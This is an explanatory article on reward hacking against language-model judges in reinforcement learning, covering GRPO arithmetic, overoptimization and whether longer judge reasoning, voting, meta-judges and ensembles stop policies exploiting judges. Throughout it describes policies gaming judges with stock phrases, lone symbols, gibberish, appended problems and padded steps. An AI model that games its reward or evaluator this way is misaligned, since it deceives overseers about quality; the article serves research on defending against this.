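# Whether extra judge reasoning and test-time compute make rewards harder to exploit

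## What does it mean to game a judge, and how can a judge use more compute?

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model answers many prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy".

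A short script can score the answer to a maths problem with a known solution, or a program with a test suite. But much of what people want from a language model, such as a good essay, can't be checked this way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, note that in general domains the criteria are varied and complex, and there is often no reference answer. Even in mathematics, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that popular rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones, because the same answer can be written in many forms (such as 180 minutes when the reference answer is 3 hours).

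Developers use a second language model, called the judge, to score the first model's outputs. When its scores are used to train a policy, the judge is also called a reward model. Older reward models return only a number. A generative reward model writes a critique and bases its score on it, and a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives a verdict.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran this loop with policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from about 117,000 user instructions. The policies wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a judge scored every answer from 0 to 9. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, and the reasoning judges used as many servers as the policy training did.

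### One training step, with numbers

The algorithm in that experiment was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares the answers to one prompt with each other. Each answer gets an advantage:

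advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, token by token.

Suppose the prompt is a hard maths problem and the policy writes eight answers. Seven are honest but wrong attempts, and the judge gives each of them 0. The eighth contains no mathematics, only an assurance that the answer is correct, and the judge gives it 1. The group mean is then 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.354. The worthless answer receives an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or roughly 2.47, and each honest attempt receives −0.35. Because of the judge's one mistake, the update for this prompt pushes the policy towards the worthless answer and away from the honest attempts.

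If the judge had accepted six of the eight answers, the same worthless answer would have had an advantage of only 0.54. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of √(7(1−q)/(8q)) (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026, *Which Loopholes Get Found?*). Each acceptance counts for more when acceptances are rare, so a judge's errors do the most damage on prompts that the policy can seldom solve honestly.

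A single training step changes the policy little, because GRPO limits how far one update can shift a token's probability, and some developers also penalize drift from the starting model. But a policy that has become slightly more likely to write the worthless answer will write it more often in the next batch, where the judge can reward it again.

### When the score and the quality part ways

The judge's score is a proxy reward, used in training in place of the quality that the developers want but cannot measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising true quality. The policy need not intend to do this, and the resulting answers need not look strange. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows an answer to a word problem about three children's drawings. Every step is right except the last, which gives 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. A judge with 7 billion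 parameters, several times the size of the policy, accepted the answer.

To detect reward hacking, researchers need a second measurement that plays no part in the training. Human ratings would work but are slow and expensive to collect in bulk. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated one large reward model's judgments as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by this gold judge, then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold judge's scores. Many later experiments use the same setup, with a strong language model as the gold judge.

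Typically, the proxy and gold scores both rise at first, because most of what a decent judge scores highly really is better. Then the gold score levels off and falls while the proxy score keeps rising. This later stage is called overoptimization. How soon it comes depends on the optimization pressure, which can be measured by the number of training steps, the number of candidates searched, or the distance the policy has moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues fitted simple formulas to the curve as a function of that distance.

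The proxy score doesn't show when the policy starts getting worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with a weak judge that ticked off items on a checklist. On HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The score from the weak judge peaked at or next to the final checkpoint.

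Random error in the judge does not by itself explain a downturn in true quality. If the proxy is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise but still raises true quality. Gao and colleagues make this argument and conclude that something besides such noise must contribute to their falling curves. One possible cause is that the judge consistently overrates a certain kind of bad answer.

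In some runs, the policy gets worse without improving first. In one of Wang's pairings, on grade-school maths problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while the policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. This is reward hacking but not quite overoptimization in the original sense, a distinction Wang also makes.

### Three ways to spend more on a verdict

Judge compute is the computation a judge uses to reach one verdict. The most direct way to increase it is to let the judge reason for longer. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, trained three versions of one 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote on average 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning before scoring an answer. A judge would need this kind of room to reason in order to redo the sum 5 + 8 + 28 instead of accepting it as written.

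Another way, called voting, is to sample several judgments of the same answer and combine them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge compares two players eight times, and a player who wins six of the eight votes gets a reward of 0.75. DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model built by Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek, gives scores from 1 to 10 and adds them up over the samples, which also yields a finer scale than any single score. Voting only helps if the judge's output varies between runs, so an old-style reward model that returns the same number each time gains nothing from it.

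The remaining option is a meta-judge, a model that scores judgments instead of answers. Some sampled critiques will be biased or careless, so DeepSeek-GRM uses a meta-judge to estimate whether each critique is correct and guide the vote accordingly.

These methods address different faults. Longer reasoning can catch mistakes that a quick reading misses. Voting reduces random variation between samples but doesn't correct errors they share. A meta-judge may detect bad reasoning behind a confident score, but it adds another model with its own flaws.

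### Three tests that a judge can pass

Judges are usually tested for static accuracy, which is how often they agree with reference labels on a fixed set of answers. A second test gives the judge trick answers, such as a lone symbol, and measures the share it accepts, which is its false-positive rate for that trick. The most demanding test involves training a policy against the judge and checking whether the proxy reward still tracks an independent measure of quality.

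Huang and colleagues ran all three on the same two judges. One was a small off-the-shelf reasoning model from DeepSeek, and the other was that model after they fine-tuned it to check maths answers. The static test used only answers that a rule-based checker had not marked correct, so the cases are harder than average. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts.

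| Test | Off-the-shelf judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Static precision / recall | 0.68 / 0.49 | 0.73 / 0.62 |
| Accepts a false claim of authority | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Accepts empty symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Accepts gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| In training | no hacking seen | hacked after about 450 iterations |

Fine-tuning improved the judge on ordinary answers but made it easier to fool with two of these three tricks. Both can happen because a fixed test set contains models' attempts to solve the problem, and hardly any of those are just a single bracket. A judge can therefore score well on the set and still accept a kind of answer that never occurs in it.

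How often a judge accepts planted tricks is also a poor guide to whether a policy will exploit it in training. Most of the exploits that the policy found against the fine-tuned judge were single symbols and gibberish. Yet the fine-tuned judge accepted planted gibberish only half as often as the off-the-shelf judge, which no policy in these experiments hacked. Planted tricks show what a judge would accept if someone submitted it. In training, only the policy submits answers, so a flaw does no harm until the policy happens to write something that triggers it. A policy can also find tricks that nobody planted, and it has many chances to do so. Each 300-step run by Lyu and colleagues submitted 76,800 answers to the judge.

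Even the training test covers only one policy, one set of prompts and one amount of optimization. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the off-the-shelf judge. Lyu and colleagues later seeded another policy with known tricks and trained it against the same judge, and in one of their three runs on hard problems the policy exploited it. The test also depends on the gold judge. If the gold judge has the same weakness as the training judge, both scores rise together and the run looks like a success. This happened with the reasoning judges of Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale.

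### The hope and the doubt

Giving a judge more compute is meant to help it check answers more carefully and reward fewer bad ones. If more thinking cuts the false-positive rate for some trick from 10% to 1%, the policy has to produce the trick ten times as often to collect the same number of rewards, and it may learn to solve the problem first. Better judging seems to help. Mahmoud and colleagues had a stronger three-member panel check the checklist items that their weak judge newly credited. The share that the panel unanimously rejected grew from 39% to 65% over the medical run. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. However, this comparison is between different judge models, so it doesn't test whether one model judges better when it uses more compute per verdict.

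The doubt is that the policy can still find any flaw that extra reasoning doesn't fix. Under GRPO, a stricter judge also increases the advantage of any trick that still gets through, because it accepts fewer answers per group. The advantage is 2.47 when the trick is the only accepted answer of eight, compared with 0.94 when the judge accepts four.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports such persistent flaws. A model trained on its own verdicts raised its pass rate on grade-school maths from 0.72 to 0.94 while its accuracy stayed at 0.20. Neither asking the judge to recompute the answer nor using stronger judges closed the gap between pass rate and accuracy, and a panel that required three model families to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The setting was extreme because Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning, which left it wrong four times out of five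 and gave the judge many wrong answers to accept.

*OSReward* (2026) tests judges on a different task, deciding whether an AI agent has completed a job on a computer. It reports that extra thinking adds a few points of accuracy to the weakest judge and almost nothing to the best ones. A majority vote of the top three judges beats the best single judge by only about one point, because the judges tend to fail on the same cases. These are static accuracies, so for the reasons above they are weak evidence about training.

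More reasoning might even make a judge easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues argue that when a judge writes out its reasoning before deciding, a misleading answer can steer that reasoning and, through it, the verdict. In their tests, a judge called xVerify, which outputs its decision directly, accepted almost none of the planted tricks. When they trained a policy against its 3-billion-parameter version, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference score throughout. That version is twice the size of the fine-tuned judge that failed and was trained differently, so the missing chain of thought is only one possible reason for its resistance.

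## How do sampled principles and critiques improve a reward model?

A good poem, a good travel plan and good legal advice have different qualities, so a judge that scores all three with a fixed list of handwritten criteria will have a list that fits some requests badly. DeepSeek-GRM, the generative reward model that Liu and colleagues built at DeepSeek, writes new criteria, called principles, for each request before it grades any answers.

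The model reads the request and one or more answers, then writes a list of principles. Next, it writes a critique judging the answers against those principles. The critique ends with a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer, and a short program extracts the scores. Because every answer gets its own score, the same model can grade one answer, compare two or rank a longer list.

### Training a judge to write useful principles

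Writing principles first does not reliably improve a judge's accuracy. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick the better of two answers in a set of difficult chat comparisons. Its accuracy was 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. When they kept only the principles that had led to a correct verdict, accuracy rose to 77.8%. For Gemma-2-27B, a smaller open model from Google, the three figures were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%.

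That filter requires knowing the right verdict in advance, so a judge cannot use it on new questions. But its results suggested that models sometimes write good principles and could learn to do so more often. Liu and colleagues' training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two stages.

In the first stage, rejective fine-tuning, an existing DeepSeek model wrote three judgments for each request in a labelled dataset. The researchers discarded every judgment whose scores contradicted the label, and dropped the request if all three judgments were right, because it was too easy. They also sampled some judgments with the correct choice included in the prompt. The critiques in these hinted judgments sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Training on about 186,000 of the remaining judgments, mixed with 1.07 million general instruction examples, taught the judge the format.

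Reinforcement learning follows, with the judge now in the role of the policy. GRPO compares four judgments of the same request, and a simple rule sets the reward for each:

reward = +1 if the answer labelled best gets a strictly higher score than every other answer

reward = −1 otherwise

A tie counts as a failure, and a one-point win earns the same reward as a nine-point win. If there is only one answer to grade, its score must equal the reference label.

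This rule doesn't check the principles or the critique, so a judgment with irrelevant principles earns +1 if its scores happen to give the correct verdict. Sound principles should still become more common over 237,000 training examples because they lead to correct verdicts more often, but the rule cannot guarantee that any particular critique makes sense. The training also needed a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the judge tended to collapse on some parts of the benchmarks, such as ordinary chat.

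Principles from the trained judge, DeepSeek-GRM, also helped other models. GPT-4o's accuracy on the difficult chat comparisons rose from 76.1% to 78.1% when it used them, a slightly larger gain than it got from the filtered principles.

### Adding up several judgments

To spend more compute on a verdict, Liu and colleagues sample k judgments and add up the scores:

total for an answer = score in judgment 1 + score in judgment 2 + … + score in judgment k

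Each judgment starts with newly written principles, so an answer can be judged by different criteria across samples. The order of the answers is also shuffled each time, since judges often favour answers in a particular position.

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of inflation for a ten-year-old. Answer A is correct but a little dry. Answer B is livelier and gets the cause of inflation wrong. Four sampled judgments might look like this:

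| Principles in the judgment | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and tone | 7 | 7 |
| Factual accuracy | 9 | 5 |
| Liveliness and examples | 6 | 7 |
| Structure and length | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 29 | 27 |

One judgment is a tie, one favours A and two favour B. A majority vote would choose B, but the sum chooses A because its four-point margin on accuracy outweighs B's two one-point margins. That is the right result here, but summing would also let one badly mistaken judgment outweigh several sound ones. The meta-judge is meant to remove such judgments before the scores are summed.

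Adding up several judgments also gives a finer scale. In the example, the averages are 7.25 and 6.75, while a judge limited to whole numbers could easily give both answers a 7. Four judgments can produce 37 different totals, from 4 to 40, and 32 judgments can produce 289. This could matter in training because if all eight answers to a prompt score 7, GRPO gives none of them an advantage and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Finer totals would separate the answers, although some of the separation would be noise.

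A scalar reward model, the older kind that returns only a number, gains nothing from resampling because it computes the score without sampling any text. Sampling varied text doesn't help either if the score stays the same. CLoud, a hybrid design, samples a critique and then passes it to an output layer that computes a number. In tests by Liu and colleagues, CLoud's critiques varied a lot between samples, but its scores hardly changed. Averaging eight samples raised its overall accuracy only from 68.5% to 68.8%.

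### How much accuracy voting adds

Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-GRM on four sets of labelled comparisons. A verdict is correct when the answer labelled best gets the highest score, and the overall figure is the mean of the four accuracies. These are the results for the version with 27 billion parameters:

| Setting | With principles | Without principles |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment, sampled at random | 67.9 | not reported |
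| One judgment, always the likeliest next word | 69.9 | 67.5 |
| 8 judgments, summed | 70.6 | 68.0 |
| 32 judgments, summed | 71.0 | not reported |

Voting over 32 sampled judgments instead of using one raises accuracy by 3.1 points. But voting needs random sampling, which makes each judgment worse. A judge that always picks the most likely next word reaches 69.9 with a single judgment, only 1.1 points below the 32-judgment vote. Much of the 3.1-point gain therefore comes from cancelling noise that the sampling introduced.

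The principles improve the score more than summing eight judgments does. Removing the principles lowers the score by 2.4 points with one judgment and 2.6 points with eight. Eight summed judgments without principles score lower than one judgment with them.

Reinforcement learning mainly improved how well the judgments combine. One sampled judgment scored 67.8 before that stage and 67.9 in the final model. Using eight judgments added 1.5 points before reinforcement learning and 2.7 points after it.

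The gains were also uneven across tasks. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.7% with 32 judgments instead of one. On PPE Correctness, which uses problems with checkable solutions, it rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%. In the coding part of that benchmark, DeepSeek-GRM chose the correct program from a pair 49.9% of the time with 32 votes, which is no better than guessing. A scalar reward model built on the same base model scored 68.8% there. When DeepSeek-GRM was given the correct solutions, its accuracy across PPE Correctness was 91.6% with a single judgment.

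Voting can also make up for a judge's smaller size, at least on one benchmark. On Reward Bench, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5 with 32 votes, while a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4 with a single judgment. The comparison favours the small model, because Liu and colleagues lacked the resources to give the large one the reinforcement learning stage and trained it on only 50,000 sampled judgments. The small model's 32 judgments also take over 20 times as much computation as the large model's one if the critiques are equally long, because the large model activates only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

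Scores on static benchmarks have risen a good deal since DeepSeek-GRM. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) reports an average of 65.2 across five reward benchmarks for the smaller, 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM, and 86.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a later general-purpose model.

### Longer reasoning and step-by-step checks

Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write long chains of thought, as a judge on 300 comparisons from Reward Bench. It scored 84.9, slightly below the 85.3 of a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM that does not reason at length. They concluded that long reasoning does not significantly improve a general-purpose judge.

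The overall gap is too small to show that R1 is worse. With 300 comparisons, chance alone can easily move a score by two points, and the larger model took the full test. R1 had also received no training as a judge. The category scores are more informative, and they suggest that long reasoning helped on tasks where the judge had to work through a problem. R1 scored 95.6 on reasoning tasks, against 84.3 for the 236-billion-parameter model, but only 73.3 on safety, against 87.8.

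In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied mostly maths and code, where a judge can check the work. They prompted off-the-shelf reasoning models to judge in two ways. An outcome evaluator reasons about the whole solution and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Its score is the probability that the model assigns to 1 relative to 0. A process evaluator does the same for each step, with a separate chain of thought each time, and then combines the step scores into one. A combined evaluator averages the outcome and process scores.

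One experiment kept the judge fixed and varied only the compute. The task was to find the first wrong step in 3,400 maths solutions. When it read each solution once, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, scored 75.5 on a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms. A majority vote over eight readings raised this to 77.8. Checking every step separately used about as much compute as the vote and scored 78.6, and combining the two methods scored 82.8. A 72-billion-parameter model specially trained to score steps without reasoning scored 78.3.

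More compute did not always help. On the easiest problems, which were grade-school maths, the vote lowered the reasoning judge's score from 83.9 with a single reading to 82.2, and separate checks lowered it to 80.3. Combining the two raised it to 86.6.

Kim and colleagues then used the judges for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a problem and the judge picks the one to submit. A fixed amount of compute allows either many answers and a quick judge, or fewer answers and a slower judge. They estimated compute as the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes 1,000 tokens and a 7-billion-parameter judge uses 3,000 tokens to check them, the check adds 30% to the compute for that answer. Checking every step separately takes much more. Kim and colleagues therefore compared reasoning judges choosing among 8 answers with direct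 judges, which score without reasoning, choosing among 64.

The results below are averages over three answer-writing models and seven benchmarks. With no selection at all, accuracy was 38.2%.

| Judge | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 32B reasoning judge, combined evaluator | 52.0 | not run |
| Qwen 72B, scores steps directly | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| Skywork 27B, scores whole answers directly | 44.8 | 45.4 |
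| RLHFlow 8B (Mistral data), scores steps directly | 39.4 | 35.5 |

Kim and colleagues report that reasoning judges have an advantage of 4.30 to 6.63%. The upper figure fits the 6.6-point gap with the Skywork model. The gap with the strongest direct judge is only 1.4 points, although that judge has more than twice as many parameters and eight times as many answers to choose from.

The weakest judge in the table shows overoptimization without any training. Its selections were best with two candidates, at 40.2%, and worse than random selection with 64. A larger pool contains more wrong answers that the judge overrates. Kim and colleagues argue that reasoning judges are less prone to this, but they tested those judges on at most 8 candidates. The reasoning judges kept improving up to that point, and most of the direct judges improved over the same range.

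Step-by-step judges also accepted fewer wrong solutions than judges that read the whole solution, with false-positive rates of 3.8% and 3.5% for two sizes of judge. But they rejected more solutions whose final answer was right. The researchers checked 90 of these rejections by hand and found that 44.4% of the flagged steps contained a real error, meaning those solutions had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

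### Training policies on these rewards

All of these gains are in static accuracy. Even in best-of-N selection, the models that write the answers are not trained on the judge's scores. Liu and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with DeepSeek-GRM to future work and say one obstacle is that writing critiques is much slower than computing a number. Kim and colleagues also leave open whether their evaluators would reduce overoptimization in training.

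DeepSeek has used generative judges to train its main models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which predates DeepSeek-GRM, a vote over six judgments raised the model's Reward Bench score from 87.0 to 89.6. The company used such votes as feedback on open-ended questions. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models on hard-to-verify tasks. The policy now grades answers itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as "highly robust" but gives no measurements of reward hacking to support this.

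*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Self-Principled Critique Tuning to Chinese creative writing. Its judge writes principles and a critique, then scores two texts against each other. On two in-house test sets, the judge was right 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, well below the 64.7% and 62.8% of the paper's scalar reward model, which had far more training data. Yet the policy trained with the judge was better, scoring 3.84 on a separate in-house measure, compared with 2.83 for a policy trained from the same base model with the scalar reward model.

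The scalar run showed clear reward hacking. Some of its answers turned into gibberish early in training, and the policy learned to append long explanations of how well it had met the request. These averaged 417 units of length, against 58 for the policy trained on the generative judge. A public writing benchmark did not detect the problem, and the scalar-trained policy scored higher on it, 8.87 against 8.29.

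Extra votes contributed almost nothing to this result. When Jia and colleagues required an answer to win two judgments instead of one, the policy's score went from 3.84 to 3.86. The comparison between judges is also confounded. The two runs used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and the generative judge compared each answer with another from the same group, while the scalar model scored answers one at a time. Either difference could have made hacking harder.

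In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) also studied creative writing, comparing judges that reason with judges that give only a verdict. They trained both kinds at five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. They then trained policies on the judges' preferences and had the gold judge rate the results. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained on the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating. By the end of training, policies trained on reasoning judges had dropped an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for policies trained on verdict-only judges.

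Static accuracy was a poor predictor of policy quality, even among checkpoints of a single reasoning judge. A checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

This is weaker evidence against reasoning than it appears. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, and the gold judge gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare the best outputs, it preferred those from the verdict-only runs in only 42 of 80 cases. In one of those runs, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. The gold judge still rated them highly, so its ratings don't reliably measure writing quality.

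Policies can exploit judges that check each step in other ways. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy trained on such a judge learned to append a different problem to its answer, and the judge graded that problem instead. The training reward reached its maximum while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. In designs without step penalties, other policies exploited the scoring formula. When the reward included the share of correct steps, they split simple operations into many trivial steps. When the formula divided the reward by the number of steps, they wrote the whole solution as one step. The process evaluator of Kim and colleagues also averages over steps, so a policy trained on it would have a similar incentive to pad its solutions. Even so, on competition maths, a policy trained on the reasoning judge's rewards outperformed one trained on ground-truth answers.

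## Which judging errors does voting remove?

When a language model judges the same answer several times, its scores differ because it samples its words at random. The scores vary around an average, and that average can itself be wrong. The score in judgment i therefore has three parts:

scoreᵢ = true quality + bias + noiseᵢ

The bias is the gap between the judge's average score for the answer and the answer's true quality, so it is the same in every judgment. The noise is whatever remains, and it averages out to zero. Each judgment starts afresh, so the noise in one is independent of the noise in the next. If the noise has variance σ², the average of k judgments has

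expected value = true quality + bias

variance = σ² / k

Averaging sixteen judgments reduces the typical size of the noise to a quarter but leaves the bias unchanged. An exploit is a bad answer with a large positive bias, so averaging more judgments doesn't change its expected reward. Adding up k scores instead of averaging them, as DeepSeek-GRM does, only multiplies the result by k.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) separates errors that are the same for every answer to a prompt from errors that depend on the answer. Errors of the first kind do no harm in training. If a judge gives all eight answers in a group two points too many, GRPO removes the excess when it subtracts the group mean. A policy can only exploit errors that favour one answer over another.

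Removing noise may make an exploit easier to learn. Suppose seven honest answers each have an expected score of 5, an exploit has an expected score of 6, and each judgment's noise has a standard deviation of 2. With one judgment per answer, the exploit outscores any given honest answer 64% of the time, and its average advantage under GRPO is about 0.4. With sixteen judgments per answer, it does so 92% of the time, and its average advantage is about 1.4. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and removing noise also helps the policy learn from honest improvements.

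*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, includes a result that points to the same conclusion. In one set of experiments, researchers made a checker accept wrong answers that contained a certain trigger. With one trigger, the policy's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

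### Majority votes

Many judges return only "accept" or "reject". If the reward is the share of judgments that accept, the result for averages still holds, and an answer with a 37% chance of acceptance earns 0.37 on average however many votes the judge casts. A majority vote is not linear, because it turns that share back into a yes or a no. With nine independent votes and a probability p of acceptance in each, the answer passes if at least five accept:

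P(pass) = Σ C(9, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ʲ, summed over j = 5 to 9

A bad answer that the judge accepts with probability p = 0.37 on each vote passes the majority vote about 21% of the time, and one with p = 0.63 passes about 79% of the time. More votes push these figures further towards 0% and 100%. Majority voting therefore rewards bad answers less often if the judge usually rejects them, but more often if it usually accepts them.

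A stricter rule can block both. If an answer needs all nine votes to pass, the one with p = 0.63 passes only 1.6% of the time. But a correct answer with a 0.95 probability of getting each vote then passes only 63% of the time, so the policy gets no reward for such answers 37% of the time.

When a judge outputs only yes or no, always choosing the more likely word gives the verdict that a large majority vote would reach, and it takes only one judgment. Voting is more useful when the judge reasons first, because different chains of thought can lead to different verdicts.

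The formula needs the probability that the judge accepts one particular answer to one particular problem. Published false-positive rates usually measure something else. Lyu and colleagues submitted fixed worthless strings to judges on 471 maths problems and counted the problems on which each judge accepted them. The off-the-shelf DeepSeek judge accepted a stock opening phrase on 37% of the problems, and its fine-tuned version accepted a lone symbol on 63%. These are shares of problems, and the same 37% can arise in very different ways:

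| Chance of acceptance in each judgment | One judgment | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 on every problem | 37% | 21% |
| 1 on 37% of problems, 0 on the rest | 37% | 37% |
| 0.70 on half the problems, 0.04 on the other half | 37% | 45% |

Voting changes nothing in the second case and makes the trick more successful in the third. Telling the cases apart would require sampling the judge repeatedly on each problem.

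### Voting against trivial answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested voting as a defence in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had seen a policy collapse during training into writing little but stock opening phrases, which its judge accepted. They then submitted ten such phrases and symbols to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The judges saw the correct answer and only had to say whether the submission matched it.

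For four of the judges, the table compares a single direct verdict with a majority vote over five verdicts, each reached by step-by-step reasoning. It shows the percentage of worthless answers accepted with each method, averaged over the ten tricks.

| Judge | All five question sets | Grade-school maths | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 → 40.4 | 12.8 → 87.6 | 9.0 → 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 → 50.9 | 87.6 → 95.5 | 51.4 → 5.3 |
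| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 → 41.5 | 79.1 → 77.9 | 55.0 → 30.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 → 69.4 | 83.4 → 96.7 | 66.2 → 43.4 |

Three of the four judges improved overall, but none became safe, and the smaller Qwen model became far easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends heavily on the model and the subject. Because they changed the prompt and the number of votes together, the test can't isolate the effect of voting. They also sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model's outputs vary little, so the new prompt probably caused most of the change, both the improvements and the decline.

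Another of their tests suggests that these errors are mostly bias. When they removed the question from the prompt and left only the submission and the correct answer, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge's acceptance rate on grade-school maths fell from 87.6% to zero. They suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of the submission. If so, more votes would not help, because the judge would probably make the same comparison each time.

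Using many different models did not solve the problem either. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, gave similar trivial answers to a panel of small language models with at most 14 billion parameters each. The panel's majority vote accepted 44% to 67% of these answers, depending on the trick.

### Panels of different models

When different models vote, some of what was bias in a single judge becomes noise in the panel, because another model may not make the same mistake. Only the part of the error that the models share survives averaging. For J judges whose errors have a shared part and an independent part of their own, Afrin and Shihab give

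variance of the average error = variance of the shared part + (variance of the individual part) / J

The same idea gives an effective number of votes. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of ρ, then J judges reduce the error variance only as much as this many independent ones:

effective votes = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. With that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

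The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. A simulation with the same error rates but independent votes predicted 94% for the panel. Unanimity was weak evidence of a correct verdict, since the panel was wrong on 9.1% of the items where all nine judges agreed.

Many of the items are ambiguous, and the "correct" label is the majority opinion of the 100 people, so some of these errors are reasonable disagreements. But ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, and 1.99 votes on a sample from Reward Bench.

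Researchers had met the same limit with scalar reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining several such models during training:

- The mean averages the scores. If one member badly overrates an answer, the average rises too, and the policy can still exploit that member.
- The worst case uses the lowest score. This works as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer, but it can hold the policy back because it is so cautious.
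- The uncertainty-weighted score starts from the mean and subtracts a penalty that grows with the members' disagreement.

None of these rules helps when every member overrates the same answer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that this happens in practice. Ensembles reduced overoptimization compared with single reward models, and they generalized better when their members were pretrained separately than when they were only fine-tuned separately. But even the separately pretrained ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors.

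Some later work has reduced the compute that ensembles need or combined their members in other ways. According to the overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), some researchers let the members share most of one network, and others averaged the weights of several reward models into one. Another line of work routes each prompt to specialized parts of a model. Using less compute per member makes room for more members, but members that share most of a network may also share more of its errors.

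*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve maths problems, with a panel of four language models judging each solution. The evaluators came from different developers, and one was the model being trained. The reward was their average log-probability of answering "Yes". It was noticeably smoother than the reward from a single evaluator, as one would expect if averaging removes noise. Accuracy on grade-school maths rose at first and then fell, while the panel's reward kept rising. Including the trained model on the panel may have made reward hacking easier, but the other three evaluators stayed fixed during training and did not prevent it.

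### Random and systematic errors in training

Purely random errors do less damage than exploitable ones. In the model that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker accepts wrong answers at one fixed rate and rejects correct answers at another. The average gap in reward between a correct and a wrong answer is then

1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

As long as the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate is positive, the policy still learns in the right direction, only more slowly. With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, this gap is 0.70. A majority vote of nine independent judgments would raise it to 0.98.

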